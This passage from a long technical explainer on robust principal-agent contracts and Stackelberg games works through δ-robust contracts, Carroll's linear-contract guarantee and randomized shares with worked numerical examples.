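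The quantal commitment also did fairly well against attackers who do not follow the quantal model. In the five-target game, it did better than the standard commitment against 12 of 18 simulated attackers and slightly worse against four. Its largest gain, up to 1.08 points, came against an attacker who always chose, from the targets that were nearly best for the attacker, the one that was worst for the defender. Its losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who concentrated on a single best response, as standard theory assumes. Because all the attackers were simulated, the results show how the commitments perform against assumed kinds of error, not how often people make such errors.

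In the five-target game, the standard and quantal commitments put decoys on the same five machines with nearly the same probabilities. The defender kept the tie and improved its payoff by adjusting the probabilities so that the attacker's choice among the tied targets mattered less. The principal in the running example cannot do this, because work is worth far more to it than shirking at any reasonable payment.

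### Paying slightly more

The usual reply is that the principal can break the tie by paying the agent slightly more, and this normally works if the agent maximises its payoff exactly. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a principal that knows only some of the agent's possible actions. In that setting, assuming that the agent breaks ties against the principal generally doesn't change the payoff the principal can guarantee.

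But a leader with limited options may be unable to make such an adjustment. Guo and colleagues give an example with four targets and one patrol, which can cover either the first three targets together or the fourth. An attacker who hits the first, second or third target gains 1, 2 or 3 if it is unguarded and loses the same amount if caught. If the patrol covers these three targets half the time, each is worth 0 to the attacker on average, and the fourth is worth less. The defender would most like an attack on the second target, where it gets 100 for a catch and 0 for a miss, so standard theory predicts an average payoff of 50.

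No small change to the patrol can make the attacker strictly prefer the second target. If the patrol covers the three targets slightly less than half the time, the third becomes the most attractive, and if it covers them slightly more, the first does. In either case, the defender gets about 0 instead of 50. Against an attacker who maximises its payoff exactly, the defender's best option is to cover the three targets slightly more than 9/14 of the time and draw the attack to the fourth, which earns the defender almost 8.8. In ten sets of randomly generated games with several patrols, Guo and colleagues found that the standard prediction was too optimistic in 18% to 38% of cases.

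Contracts are more flexible because the principal can usually adjust the payment for each outcome separately. They still have this problem if the agent can mix other actions to produce the same odds over outcomes at the same average cost. The mix then gives the agent the same expected payoff as the intended action under every contract, so no payments can make the intended action strictly best.

Even when the principal can break the tie, a tiny margin does not help against an agent who makes larger mistakes. The margin has to be comparable to the differences that the agent tends to miss. For example, an agent who follows the quantal response model might pick the better of two actions 73% of the time when their payoffs to the agent differ by 0.1. At a payment of 1.26, working is better by only 0.008, so this agent works about 52% of the time and the principal's expected payoff is about 4.5.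 At a payment of 2, the agent works more than 99% of the time and the principal's expected payoff is about 7.2.

The leader in the two-by-two game has the same problem. If it plays Up 49% of the time instead of 50%, the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader expects 2.49. But the follower loses only 0.02 by playing Left, and the leader then gets 0.49. Extreme caution does not always solve the problem. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, construct a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the standard commitment and the maximin commitment both fall at least 0.25 short of what the leader could guarantee against a follower who makes small errors.

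Larger margins can substantially reduce the leader's payoff. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) reports simulations in which the follower's payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the leader makes the response it prefers better for the follower than any other by a fixed margin. On average, a margin of 0.001 did not measurably reduce the leader's payoff, a margin of 0.01 reduced it by 2% to 3%, and a margin of 0.1 reduced it by 21% to 39%.

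## What does it cost to guard against every near-optimal response?

A margin protects the principal only against mistakes smaller than the margin, and widening it costs money. In the design problem that Bacchiocchi and colleagues study, the principal chooses the largest mistake to guard against, then looks for the contract that gives it the highest payoff when the agent makes the most damaging mistake within that limit. With contracts, the principal can always guard against small mistakes at low cost. In other Stackelberg games, the same protection can mean giving up much more of the payoff, and finding the best commitment can take too long to be feasible.

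### Robust contracts

A δ-best response is any action whose payoff to the agent is less than δ below the maximum. With Rᵢ for the expected reward from action i and Tᵢ for the expected payment, as before, a contract guarantees the principal

min over all δ-best responses i of (Rᵢ − Tᵢ)

An optimal δ-robust contract makes this guarantee as large as possible. The guarantee is useful even when the agent is not hostile, because the principal does not have to predict which near-optimal action the agent will take.

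In the running example, the agent gains 0.8t − 1 by working rather than shirking. Shirking stops being a δ-best response once this gain reaches δ, so the principal must pay t = 1.25(1 + δ). The principal then gets 0.9 × (10 − t) = 7.875 − 1.125δ.

| δ | Payment on success | Principal's guaranteed payoff | Principal's payoff if the agent shirks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.375 | 7.76 | 0.86 |
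| 0.4 | 1.75 | 7.43 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 8.75 | 1.13 | 0.13 |

Once δ passes about 6.1, the principal does better by offering nothing and accepting the maximin value of 1.

A single δ can cover several of the failures distinguished in the first section. An agent whose cost is 2, when the principal believes it is 1, looks to the principal like an agent that errs by up to 1. It needs a payment of 2.5 to work, the same as for δ = 1. An agent that takes satisfaction worth 0.5 in the principal's failure gains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by shirking, so it needs a payment of 1.75, the same as for δ = 0.4. Gan and colleagues consider this the main advantage of the approach over earlier robust methods, which each assumed a particular cause, such as uncertainty about the follower's payoffs or the follower's imperfect view of the leader's commitment.

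### How high the price can go

Bacchiocchi and colleagues bound the price of robustness for all contract problems in which rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can opt out, meaning that it has an action that costs it nothing and earns the principal nothing. Write OPT for the principal's payoff under the best standard contract, OPT(δ) for the most it can guarantee, and W for the highest welfare that any action creates. Then

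OPT − 2√δ + δ ≤ OPT(δ) ≤ W − δ

If δ is larger than W, the principal can guarantee only zero.

To prove the lower bound, start from the best standard contract and move every payment a fraction √δ of the way towards the principal's reward for that outcome, so that tⱼ becomes (1 − √δ)tⱼ + √δ rⱼ. Let Uᵢ = Rᵢ − Tᵢ be the principal's payoff from action i under the old contract. Under the new one,

agent's payoff from i: Tᵢ − cᵢ + √δ Uᵢ

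principal's payoff from i: (1 − √δ)Uᵢ

The agent now receives its old pay plus a share √δ of the principal's old profit. Let a be the action the agent took under the old contract, so that Uₐ = OPT, and let b be any δ-best response to the new one. The agent's old payoff from a was at least as high as from b, so a is now better for it by at least √δ(OPT − U_b). Since b is a δ-best response, this difference is less than δ, and therefore U_b > OPT − √δ. The principal keeps a share 1 − √δ of U_b, which is more than

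(1 − √δ)(OPT − √δ) = OPT − √δ − √δ·OPT + δ

This is at least OPT − 2√δ + δ, because OPT is at most 1.

The new contract gives the agent a stake in the principal's profit, so that any error costing the principal a lot also costs the agent at least δ. Smaller errors can still occur, and a larger stake would limit them further but cost the principal more. By the same argument, the loss with a stake of s is at most s + δ/s − δ, which is smallest at s = √δ.

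The upper bound follows from the agent's freedom to opt out. If a contract guarantees the principal a positive payoff, opting out cannot be a δ-best response, because it would earn the principal nothing. The agent's best action must therefore give the agent at least δ. That action creates welfare of at most W, so the principal cannot count on more than W − δ.

Dividing all payoffs by 10 and adding an opt-out action that never succeeds lets us apply the bounds to the running example. OPT is then 0.7875 and W is 0.8. A mistake worth 1 in the original units becomes δ = 0.1.

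| | Payoffs divided by 10 | Original units |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.255 | 2.55 |
| Contract used in the proof | about 0.54 | about 5.4 |
| Optimal robust contract | 0.675 | 6.75 |
| Upper bound | 0.7 | 7 |

The contract used in the proof pays the agent about 0.40 on success, although 0.25 would be enough. It pays more because it gives the agent a stake of √0.1, or about 32%, in the principal's old profit. A stake of one seventh would make working better than shirking by exactly 0.1 and yield the optimal robust contract, which pays 0.25.

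The lower bound is pessimistic here because the agent has no actions between working and shirking. Suppose instead that success is worth 1 and the agent can choose any probability of success at no cost. In standard theory, the principal pays nothing and expects 1, since the agent is indifferent and breaks the tie in the principal's favour. If the principal pays a share α, an agent willing to lose up to δ may choose a success probability as low as 1 − δ/α. The principal is then guaranteed an expected payoff of (1 − α)(1 − δ/α), which is largest at α = √δ, where it equals the lower bound of 1 − 2√δ + δ. At δ = 0.01 this is 0.81, so guarding against mistakes that lose the agent up to 1% of the project's value costs the principal 19% of that value. If the agent could choose only between certain success and certain failure, a payment of 0.01 would be enough and the principal would keep 0.99, which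 is the upper bound.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues use a similar case with finitely many actions to show that no better lower bound of this form exists. They also prove that OPT(δ) changes continuously and approaches OPT as δ shrinks, even when no payments can make the intended action strictly best for the agent.

### Leaders who cannot pay

Gan and colleagues had introduced the same idea for Stackelberg games two years earlier. In a robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the commitment that does best against the follower's worst δ-best response. Their definition, like the one for contracts, counts a response only if it is less than δ below the maximum. Gan and colleagues prove that this strict inequality ensures a best commitment exists, and they give a game in which the leader has none if responses exactly δ below the maximum also count. The running example has the same problem.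 At a payment of 2.5, shirking is exactly 1 worse than working, so it is not a δ-best response for δ = 1. If the definition included it, the principal would have to pay more than 2.5 and would have no best contract, just as when it has to break the tie at 1.25.

How much payoff the leader loses by protecting itself depends on how strongly it can influence the follower. Gan and colleagues measure this influence by the inducibility gap Δ. For every follower action, the leader has a commitment that makes that action better for the follower than any other by at least Δ, and Δ is the largest number for which this holds. In the two-by-two game from the previous section, the follower gets 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. The leader can make either response better by 1, so Δ = 1.

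If δ is smaller than Δ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most δ/Δ. The proof mixes the standard commitment, under which the follower likes the intended response at least as much as any other, with a second commitment that makes that response better for the follower by Δ. If the leader puts weight 1 − δ/Δ on the first and δ/Δ on the second, the intended response is better for the follower by at least δ, so no other response is within δ of it. The leader keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ/Δ of its standard payoff, because its payoff from the second commitment is at least zero.

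In the two-by-two game, the leader's standard commitment is to play Up half the time, which gives an expected payoff of 2.5. To guard against δ = 0.2, the leader puts weight 0.8 on this commitment and 0.2 on Down, so it plays Up 40% of the time and gets 2.4. The payoff it can guarantee falls steadily to 2 as δ rises to 1. Above δ = 1, no commitment can rule out Left, and the leader can secure at most the maximin value of 1, by always playing Up.

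The guarantee never rises as δ grows, and it never falls below the maximin value. When δ exceeds every payoff difference the follower could face, every action is a δ-best response, so the guarantee equals the maximin value. Once δ exceeds Δ, the guarantee can fall in jumps. Gan and colleagues construct a game with five actions on each side in which the leader's guarantee drops from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as δ passes successive multiples of a small number. If that number is 0.01, the guarantee falls by 80% as δ rises from 0.01 to just above 0.04.

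When Δ is zero, even the smallest positive δ can sharply reduce the principal's guarantee. In the patrol example of Guo and colleagues, the defender cannot make the attacker strictly prefer the second target, so any positive δ cuts the defender's guarantee from 50 to less than 9. A principal that can pay the agent avoids such a large drop without having to rule out every other response. It can share its profit so that the responses it fails to rule out are nearly as good for it as the intended one.

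In the game by Gan and colleagues mentioned earlier, neither the standard commitment nor the maximin commitment can replace the robust one. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 |

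The standard commitment, 1, relies on the follower choosing A over B even though the follower is indifferent between them. If the follower chooses B, the leader gets 0.25. The maximin commitment, 3, also yields 0.25, because it guards against C. But when the leader plays 2, the follower would lose 0.5 by choosing C. For any δ up to 0.5, playing 2 therefore guarantees the leader 0.5, twice what either of the other commitments guarantees.

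### Why robust contracts are easier to compute

A computer can quickly find the standard commitment in a Stackelberg game of this kind, but finding the robust one is much harder. For each response, the leader can either make it unattractive to the follower or ensure it does little harm. With n responses, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of these choices. Gan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that have none known. It remains NP-hard even if the leader accepts a payoff within 1/(2n) of the best.

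Their proof uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of a given collection of three-item sets together contain every item exactly once. They build a game in which the leader has one action for each set. For each item, the follower has a harmful response that the leader can rule out only by playing the sets containing that item often enough. Playing a set also makes another response possible, which does harm unless the leader plays that set often. To get a good guarantee, the leader must therefore play each set often or hardly at all, and choosing which sets to play often amounts to solving the exact cover problem.

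Contracts are easier because the payment cancels when the two parties' payoffs are added. Suppose the principal has guessed which action is the agent's best response and which δ-best response is worst for itself. Let A be the agent's payoff from the first and P the principal's payoff from the second. Every other action i must then satisfy at least one of these conditions:

unattractive to the agent: Tᵢ ≤ cᵢ + A − δ

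no worse for the principal: Tᵢ ≤ Rᵢ − P

Both conditions put a ceiling on the expected payment Tᵢ, so only the higher ceiling matters. The first is higher when the action's welfare, Rᵢ − cᵢ, is below A + P − δ, and the second is higher when it is above. Because this threshold is the same for every action, the principal can rank the actions by welfare and solve one linear program for each of the n + 1 places where the threshold could fall.

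Repeating this for every pair of guesses takes n²(n + 1) linear programs. With 50 actions, that is 127,500, while the exact method that Gan and colleagues give for Stackelberg games would take more than 10¹⁷. In those games, the leader's and follower's payoffs from a response need not add up to a fixed amount, so no single threshold separates the responses.

Bulinski and colleagues recommend robust methods for almost every game in which the best commitment is random, but say they do not scale. This objection applies mainly when Δ is small, because if Δ is well above δ, the leader can quickly compute the mixed commitment from the proof above and lose at most δ/Δ. Gan and colleagues also give an approximation method for the general case, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The method is more useful in theory than in practice, since for ten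 actions on each side and an accuracy of 0.1, their bound on its running time is about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, while the exact method needs at most about 100,000 linear programs.

The same difficulty arises when the principal influences the agent with information instead of payments. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a rule for revealing what it knows, and a receiver then acts on what it learns. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with a seller whose apples are good one time in three. A buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one. The seller labels every good apple "probably good", along with just under half of the bad ones. A labelled apple is then slightly more likely to be good than bad, so the buyer takes it, and the seller sells almost two thirds of the apples. But a buyer who believes that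 only 32% of all apples are good would buy none. To make buying a labelled apple better than refusing it by 0.1 on average, the seller can label only about 41% of the bad apples, which reduces its sales to about 61% of all apples.

This case is simple because it has only two kinds of apple and two actions. Yang and Zhang give fast methods that work when either number is small, but prove that finding the best robust rule is NP-hard in general. They also show that the sender can't always limit itself to recommending a single action without losing payoff, as it can in standard theory. In one example with two actions and three possible states of the world, this restriction halves the sender's payoff.

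Some contract problems are too large even for the faster method. An agent that can carry out any combination of 20 tasks has more than a million actions. *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (2026) studies a search procedure for such problems that tries different contracts and uses the agent's response to each. If these responses give the agent up to τ less than its optimal payoff, the principal's additional loss is of order τ/ε, where ε is the accuracy of the search. This result is weaker than a δ-robust guarantee because it covers only the responses the procedure receives, not every response the agent might choose.

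### Learning about an unknown agent

All these methods require the principal to know the agent's payoffs. Gan and colleagues consider a leader who doesn't know them but can try any pair of actions and observe both players' payoffs with random noise, as in a simulator. The leader tries each pair often enough to estimate every payoff to within ε, then computes a robust commitment for a margin of δ + 2ε instead of δ. The margin grows by 2ε because errors of up to ε in two payoffs can change the difference between them by up to 2ε. With ten actions on each side, an accuracy of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 1,660 trials of each pair.

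The leader then gets at least what it could have guaranteed with full knowledge against errors of δ + 4ε, minus 2ε. If δ is well below Δ, this is only slightly less than the true optimum. If δ is at least Δ, the guarantee may drop sharply between δ and δ + 4ε, and more data may not help. For any number of trials, Gan and colleagues can construct a game in which every learning method has at least a one-in-three chance of falling short of the optimum by 0.5 or more.

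Bacchiocchi and colleagues study a principal with less information, who offers a contract in each of T rounds and sees only the outcome, while the agent's costs and probabilities may vary from round to round. Their method tries contracts from an evenly spaced grid and gradually favours those that have paid well. With m possible outcomes, the average shortfall from the best robust contract shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2(m+1))). Halving the shortfall takes about 64 times as many rounds when there are two outcomes and about 16,000 times as many when there are six. Even the best possible method would need about 256 times as many rounds with six outcomes. The analysis assumes that the agent treats each round separately and doesn't shirk now to get a better contract later.

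### Several agents at once

A principal with several agents also faces the risk that they may settle into a pattern of behaviour it did not intend, even if none of them errs. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, give an example with two followers, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. The followers get nothing unless their choices match, and the leader loses whatever they gain. The table shows each follower's payoff.

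| | Both choose 0 | Both choose 1 | Choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Leader plays 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Any matching pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither follower gains by changing its choice alone. A leader that assumes the followers will pick its preferred equilibrium plays 1 and expects to lose 2. But the followers would much rather have 100 each, in which case the leader loses 200. If it had played 0, it would have lost at most 6.

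With one follower, it is arguable that ties will break in the leader's favour, because the follower loses nothing by it. Here both followers would lose 99 by favouring the leader. A small margin doesn't help either, because in each equilibrium each follower's action is already strictly best given what the other does.

Small errors can also matter more with several followers. In another example by Li and colleagues, two followers each choose a level of activity, and both earn more as either level rises, provided that neither is zero. The only exact equilibrium is for both to choose zero, because at any positive level each would always want to go higher. The leader can get 4 in that equilibrium. However, if both followers choose 99, each is within 0.01 of the most it could earn by changing its own level. As the permitted error shrinks towards zero, near-equilibria still exist at ever higher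 levels, and the leader can guarantee at most 1. With only one agent, a principal's guarantee always approaches OPT as δ shrinks.

A more favourable result applies to contracts that pay each agent a share of a joint reward. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) assumes that the reward is submodular, meaning that an extra action adds less when the agents are already doing more. The principal can then start from any contract and any equilibrium under it, and construct a new contract that secures a constant fraction of its payoff from that equilibrium in every coarse correlated equilibrium. These are patterns of play, possibly coordinated, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. The principal doesn't need to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, but it may have to give up a substantial part of its payoff.

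### Choosing δ

How well a robust contract works depends on the principal's choice of δ, which the theory takes as given. If δ is too high, the principal pays for protection it doesn't need. In the running example, guarding against δ = 3 instead of δ = 1 costs 2.25, even if the agent never errs by more than 1. If δ is too low, the guarantee fails completely. At a payment of 2.5, an agent willing to give up slightly more than 1 can shirk and leave the principal with 0.75, less than it would get by offering nothing. Some researchers therefore replace the fixed limit with a bound that weakens gradually as the agent's errors grow.

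The principal might choose δ by asking how often the agent would err without the extra pay. By the same comparison used earlier for a payment of 2, it is worth paying 2.5 to ensure work if an agent paid 1.25 would shirk more than about 16% of the time. The robust method doesn't use such frequencies. It protects against every mistake within the limit, however rare, but not against mistakes just outside it.

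The principal also measures δ with its own model of the agent. If the model overestimates the agent's gain from working by 0.5, a margin of 1 is really only 0.5. If the model omits one of the agent's actions, the principal can't rely on any value of δ and needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on a complete list of actions.

Experiments can suggest a value for δ, but people's departures from payoff maximisation have no obvious upper limit. In the Melbourne experiment, about half of the challenged buyers who had told the biggest lies gave up at least 75 to refuse the arbitrator's offer. A designer who had seen only the buyers who told the smallest lies might have set δ at 40.

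## What can a principal guarantee without knowing all the agent's options?

A δ-robust contract does not protect against an action missing from the principal's model. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal that knows some of the agent's actions but cannot estimate, even roughly, how likely the agent is to have others. The agent knows all its actions and picks the one that gives it the highest payoff. The principal judges each contract by the lowest expected payoff the principal could get from it, across all possibilities for the unknown actions. By this standard, the best contract is a linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

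The result bears on the old puzzle of why real contracts are simpler than the textbook one. The textbook contract pays most for the outcomes that best indicate effort, so writing it requires knowing the exact odds of each outcome under each action. Carroll points out in a later survey that real performance contracts contain no ratios of these odds, and that a few simple forms, including linear ones, turn up in very different situations. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1987 that linear contracts are popular because they are robust. They doubted that anyone could make this point effectively with a standard model, which gives every uncertainty a probability.

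### How sharing output creates a guarantee

Suppose the agent receives a share α of output, and let U be the most it can earn under this contract from an action the principal knows about. Further actions only add to the agent's choices, so it earns at least U whatever else it can do. Its expected pay is at least U too, because no action has a negative cost. The principal keeps 1 − α of output for every α it pays out, so

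principal's expected payoff = ((1 − α)/α) × agent's expected pay ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × U

If the known action produces R on average and costs c, then U = αR − c, and the guarantee is

(1 − α)(R − c/α) = R + c − αR − c/α

The principal's guaranteed payoff is largest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². A principal that knows several actions bases the share on the action with the largest √R − √c.

In the running example, working produces 9 on average and costs 1. The best share to give the agent is therefore 1/3. The guarantee is (√9 − √1)² = 4, because the agent can earn 2 by working and the principal always gets twice what it pays the agent.

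| Agent's share | Payment on success | Least the agent can earn | Principal's guarantee | Principal's payoff if the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 7.875 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

At a share of 1/3, the worst unknown action takes no effort and succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time. The agent prefers it to working, and the principal gets about 4. At the standard payment of 1.25, the agent earns so little from working that it would prefer even an effortless action that succeeds just over 10% of the time.

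### Why no other contract guarantees more

With only success and failure, any contract that pays nothing for failure is linear, so Carroll's theorem matters more when output can take other values. Suppose output can be 0, 5 or 10, and working still produces 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A bonus contract pays 3.33 whenever output is at least 5. The agent earns 2 by working, but it might also know an effortless way to produce 5 with probability 0.6, which would also earn it 2 and leave the principal with only 0.6 × (5 − 3.33) = 1.

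Carroll's proof turns any such contract into a linear one with at least as good a guarantee. The contract can be plotted on a graph with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. Every action, known or unknown, gives a point whose coordinates are its average output and average pay. These points fill the smallest convex region that contains the plotted contract. The agent accepts only points at height U or above, and the principal's payoff is output minus pay, so the worst point for the principal, Q, normally lies where the line at height U meets the region's left edge.

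The principal can replace the old contract with the straight line that touches the region at Q and lies on or above the rest of it. This line pays at least as much as the old contract for every output, so the agent can still secure at least U. Along the line, the principal's payoff rises with the agent's pay, so the principal gets at least what it got at Q. If the line pays something when output is zero, the principal can subtract that amount from every payment without changing the agent's choice, which leaves a linear contract.

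For the bonus contract, the line runs through the payments for 0 and 5 and gives the agent two thirds of output. The agent then secures 5, and the principal's guarantee rises from 1 to 2.5. Lowering the agent's share to one third raises the principal's guarantee to 4.

A nonlinear contract can sometimes match the best linear one. Here, paying 3.33 for an output of 10 and nothing for 5 also guarantees 4, because working never produces 5. Carroll shows that only linear contracts are optimal if every known action, apart from doing nothing, can produce every output. He also shows that the principal gains nothing by letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts, even though the agent knows its own options.

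### If the agent also makes mistakes

Carroll's agent never errs. If it may instead take any δ-best response, known or unknown, its expected pay can fall to about U − δ but no lower. The guarantee of a linear contract becomes

((1 − α)/α) × (αR − c − δ) = (1 − α)(R − (c + δ)/α)

The error has the same effect as raising the cost of the known action from c to c + δ. The best share is therefore √((c + δ)/R), and the guarantee is (√R − √(c + δ))². In the running example this is (3 − √(1 + δ))².

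| δ | Agent's share | Guarantee with unknown actions | Guarantee if the principal knows every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 4 | 7.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 3.30 | 7.43 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 2.51 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

At δ = 3, the agent's share is 2/3 and working earns it 5, but it may settle for 2. An effortless action that produces 3 on average pays the agent 2 and leaves the principal with 1. Once δ reaches 8, no share guarantees the principal anything. Nonlinear contracts do no better, because the straight-line argument still works with U − δ in place of U.

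Small errors lower the principal's guarantee more here than when it knew every action. Guarding against δ = 1 lowers it by about 1.5, compared with about 1.1 before. At a share of 1/3, the principal keeps 2 for every 1 it pays the agent, so each unit the agent gives up by mistake can reduce the principal's payoff by 2. A higher share reduces this ratio, which is why the best share rises with δ. By δ = 3, the share is high enough that the total loss is 3, less than the roughly 3.4 lost when the principal knows every action.

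A contract designed only to protect against the agent's errors gives little protection against unknown actions. A payment of 2.5 guarantees the principal 6.75 against errors of up to 1 if the principal knows all the agent's actions, but only 0.75 otherwise. A contract designed to protect against unknown actions does give some protection against errors. At a share of 1/3, the agent earns 1.67 more by working than by shirking, so only an error of at least 1.67 would make it shirk.

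### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee requires the agent's pay to fall whenever the principal's payoff does. Carroll's model ensures this by setting the lowest possible output at zero, which is also the lowest possible payment. Suppose output can fall to −10, while the contract still pays a third of any positive output and nothing otherwise. An unknown action might yield 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, at no cost to the agent. The agent then earns 0.6 × 3.33 = 2, the same as from working. The principal gets 0.6 × 6.67 − 0.4 × 10 = 0, so the principal's guarantee has fallen from 4 to 0.

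A principal that knows the worst possible output can repair the contract by paying the agent a share of output above that level. When the worst output is −10, the best share is about 0.23. The agent then receives 4.59 after a success, 2.29 after an ordinary failure and nothing after a loss of 10. Paying for ordinary failure gives the agent something to lose by gambling, but it is expensive, and the principal's guaranteed payoff recovers only to (√19 − 1)² − 10, or about 1.28. If losses of more than 16 are possible, no contract of this kind guarantees the principal a positive payoff.

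Limited liability also matters, because without it the principal could sell the project to the agent for a fixed price of 8 and receive that sum whatever the agent did. The agent would then bear the consequences of both unknown actions and mistakes.

The model also assumes that no action has a negative cost, which rules out actions that the agent would enjoy or profit from privately. Carroll can relax this assumption if the principal knows an upper limit b on such benefits. This has the same effect as adding b to the cost of every action, so the guarantee in the running example becomes (3 − √(1 + b))². A private benefit of up to 3 therefore lowers the guarantee as much as an error of up to 3. Carroll warns that the model does not suit cases where the benefits could be very large, such as when the agent might steal all the output. The same difficulty arises if the agent enjoys harming the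 principal.

### Drawing the share at random

A principal can guarantee more than 4 by choosing the share at random before offering the contract. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that some lottery guarantees more than any fixed contract whenever there is a best fixed share above zero. In his proof, the principal tosses a coin to choose between the best share and a slightly lower one.

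In the running example, let the two shares be 1/3 and 0.233. At a share of 1/3, the unknown action that is worst for the principal takes no effort and produces 6 on average. At 0.233, the worst one also takes no effort but produces only 4.7. If the agent has both, it picks the more productive one under either share, since neither takes any effort. An adversary's best response to this lottery is to give the agent the action that produces 6. The principal then gets 4 at the higher share and 4.6 at the lower one, or 4.3 on average.

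*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra, 2024) and *Optimal Robust Contract Design* independently found the best possible lottery. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) merged the two papers under the first one's title. The principal draws a share α between 0 and some maximum α*, with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α), and the agent receives a linear contract whatever the draw.

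The reason for this density lies in how the agent's payoff depends on its share. A small rise in the share increases the agent's payoff by that rise times the output it is producing. The agent's payoff at α* is therefore the sum of all these increases as the share goes up from zero. At each share the principal keeps 1 − α of the output, and the density cancels that factor exactly. As a result, its expected payoff is the agent's payoff at α* divided by −ln(1 − α*). Writing U(α) for the most the agent can earn from a known action at share α, the best guarantee is

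max over α of U(α) / (−ln(1 − α))

In the running example, α* is about 0.433 and the guarantee is about 5.1. The share exceeds 1/3 in about 28% of draws, and in about 24% it is too low to make working better than shirking. The lottery raises the principal's worst-case payoff but lowers the payoff when the agent has no unknown actions. In that case, the principal still gets only 5.1 on average, compared with 6 under a fixed share of 1/3.

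The gain can be much larger than this. If the principal knows of only one action, the ratio of the best lottery's guarantee to the best fixed contract's grows without limit as that action's cost approaches its expected output. The agent can gain too. In an example from Kambhampati and colleagues, one known action produces 4 at a cost of 1 and the other produces 1.25 for free. The best fixed contract pays the agent essentially nothing and guarantees the principal 1.25, while the best lottery guarantees the principal 1.53 and almost always gives the agent a positive share.

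All these gains depend on the agent's options being settled before the principal draws the share. Kambhampati notes that a principal has no reason to randomise if it expects the worst case to adapt to the contract drawn. In the running example, the lottery would then guarantee only about 2.9, less than the 4 from a fixed share. Assuming that the options are settled first is reasonable if the principal's doubts concern the agent's skills or equipment, which the draw cannot change, but less so if the agent reads its contract and then looks for ways to exploit it.

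Tie-breaking hardly matters to any of these guarantees, because the worst case includes actions that are slightly better for the agent and almost as bad for the principal. The exception is a contract that pays nothing. In the running example, this contract guarantees 1 if ties favour the principal, because the agent is willing to shirk rather than do something worse. If ties go against the principal, it guarantees 0, although giving the agent a very small share still guarantees almost 1.

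### Using past responses instead of costs

Carroll's principal must know at least one action and what it costs the agent. A firm is more likely to know what its workers produced under the pay schemes it has already tried. *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022) studies a principal who has only this information. It assumes that the agent chose the action that was best for itself under each past contract and can always produce nothing at no cost.

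A principal that has observed only one past contract can do no better than keep it. Suppose it has paid 2 for success and the agent has succeeded 90% of the time, earning the principal 7.2 on average. The agent's expected pay is 1.8, so its cost could be anything up to 1.8. If the principal cuts the payment to 1.9, expected pay falls to 1.71 and the agent may stop working. The agent may also respond to a higher payment by carrying on as before and collecting more.

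Carroll's formula applies again if the principal also knows an upper limit on the agent's cost. With a limit of ĉ, a new linear contract guarantees (3 − √ĉ)², which beats the 7.2 from the old contract only if ĉ is below about 0.1. With a limit of 1, for example, the new contract would guarantee only 4.

The principal can learn more from two past contracts than from one, because the agent's choice under each contract limits what the action chosen under the other can have cost. The best guarantee then sometimes comes from mixing one past contract with a contract that gives the agent the entire output. If both past contracts were linear, however, the principal should keep the more profitable one.

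Antic and Georgiadis applied the method to an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Seven groups, each of more than 500 people, worked under different pay schemes. Average scores ranged from 1,521 points with no performance pay to 2,188 with an 80-cent bonus for reaching 2,000. For each of the 127 possible combinations of these schemes, Antic and Georgiadis supposed that the principal had already tried those schemes, and they varied how much a point was worth to the principal. In every case, the most profitable scheme already tried gave the best guarantee.

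They suggest that this may explain why firms seldom experiment with pay. The explanation applies only to a firm that judges the next contract in isolation, because the guarantee leaves out the value of what the firm would learn from a trial. The method also assumes that all workers are identical and make no mistakes. The people who scored 1,521 points without performance pay fit the method's assumptions only if effort was no burden to them.

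### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

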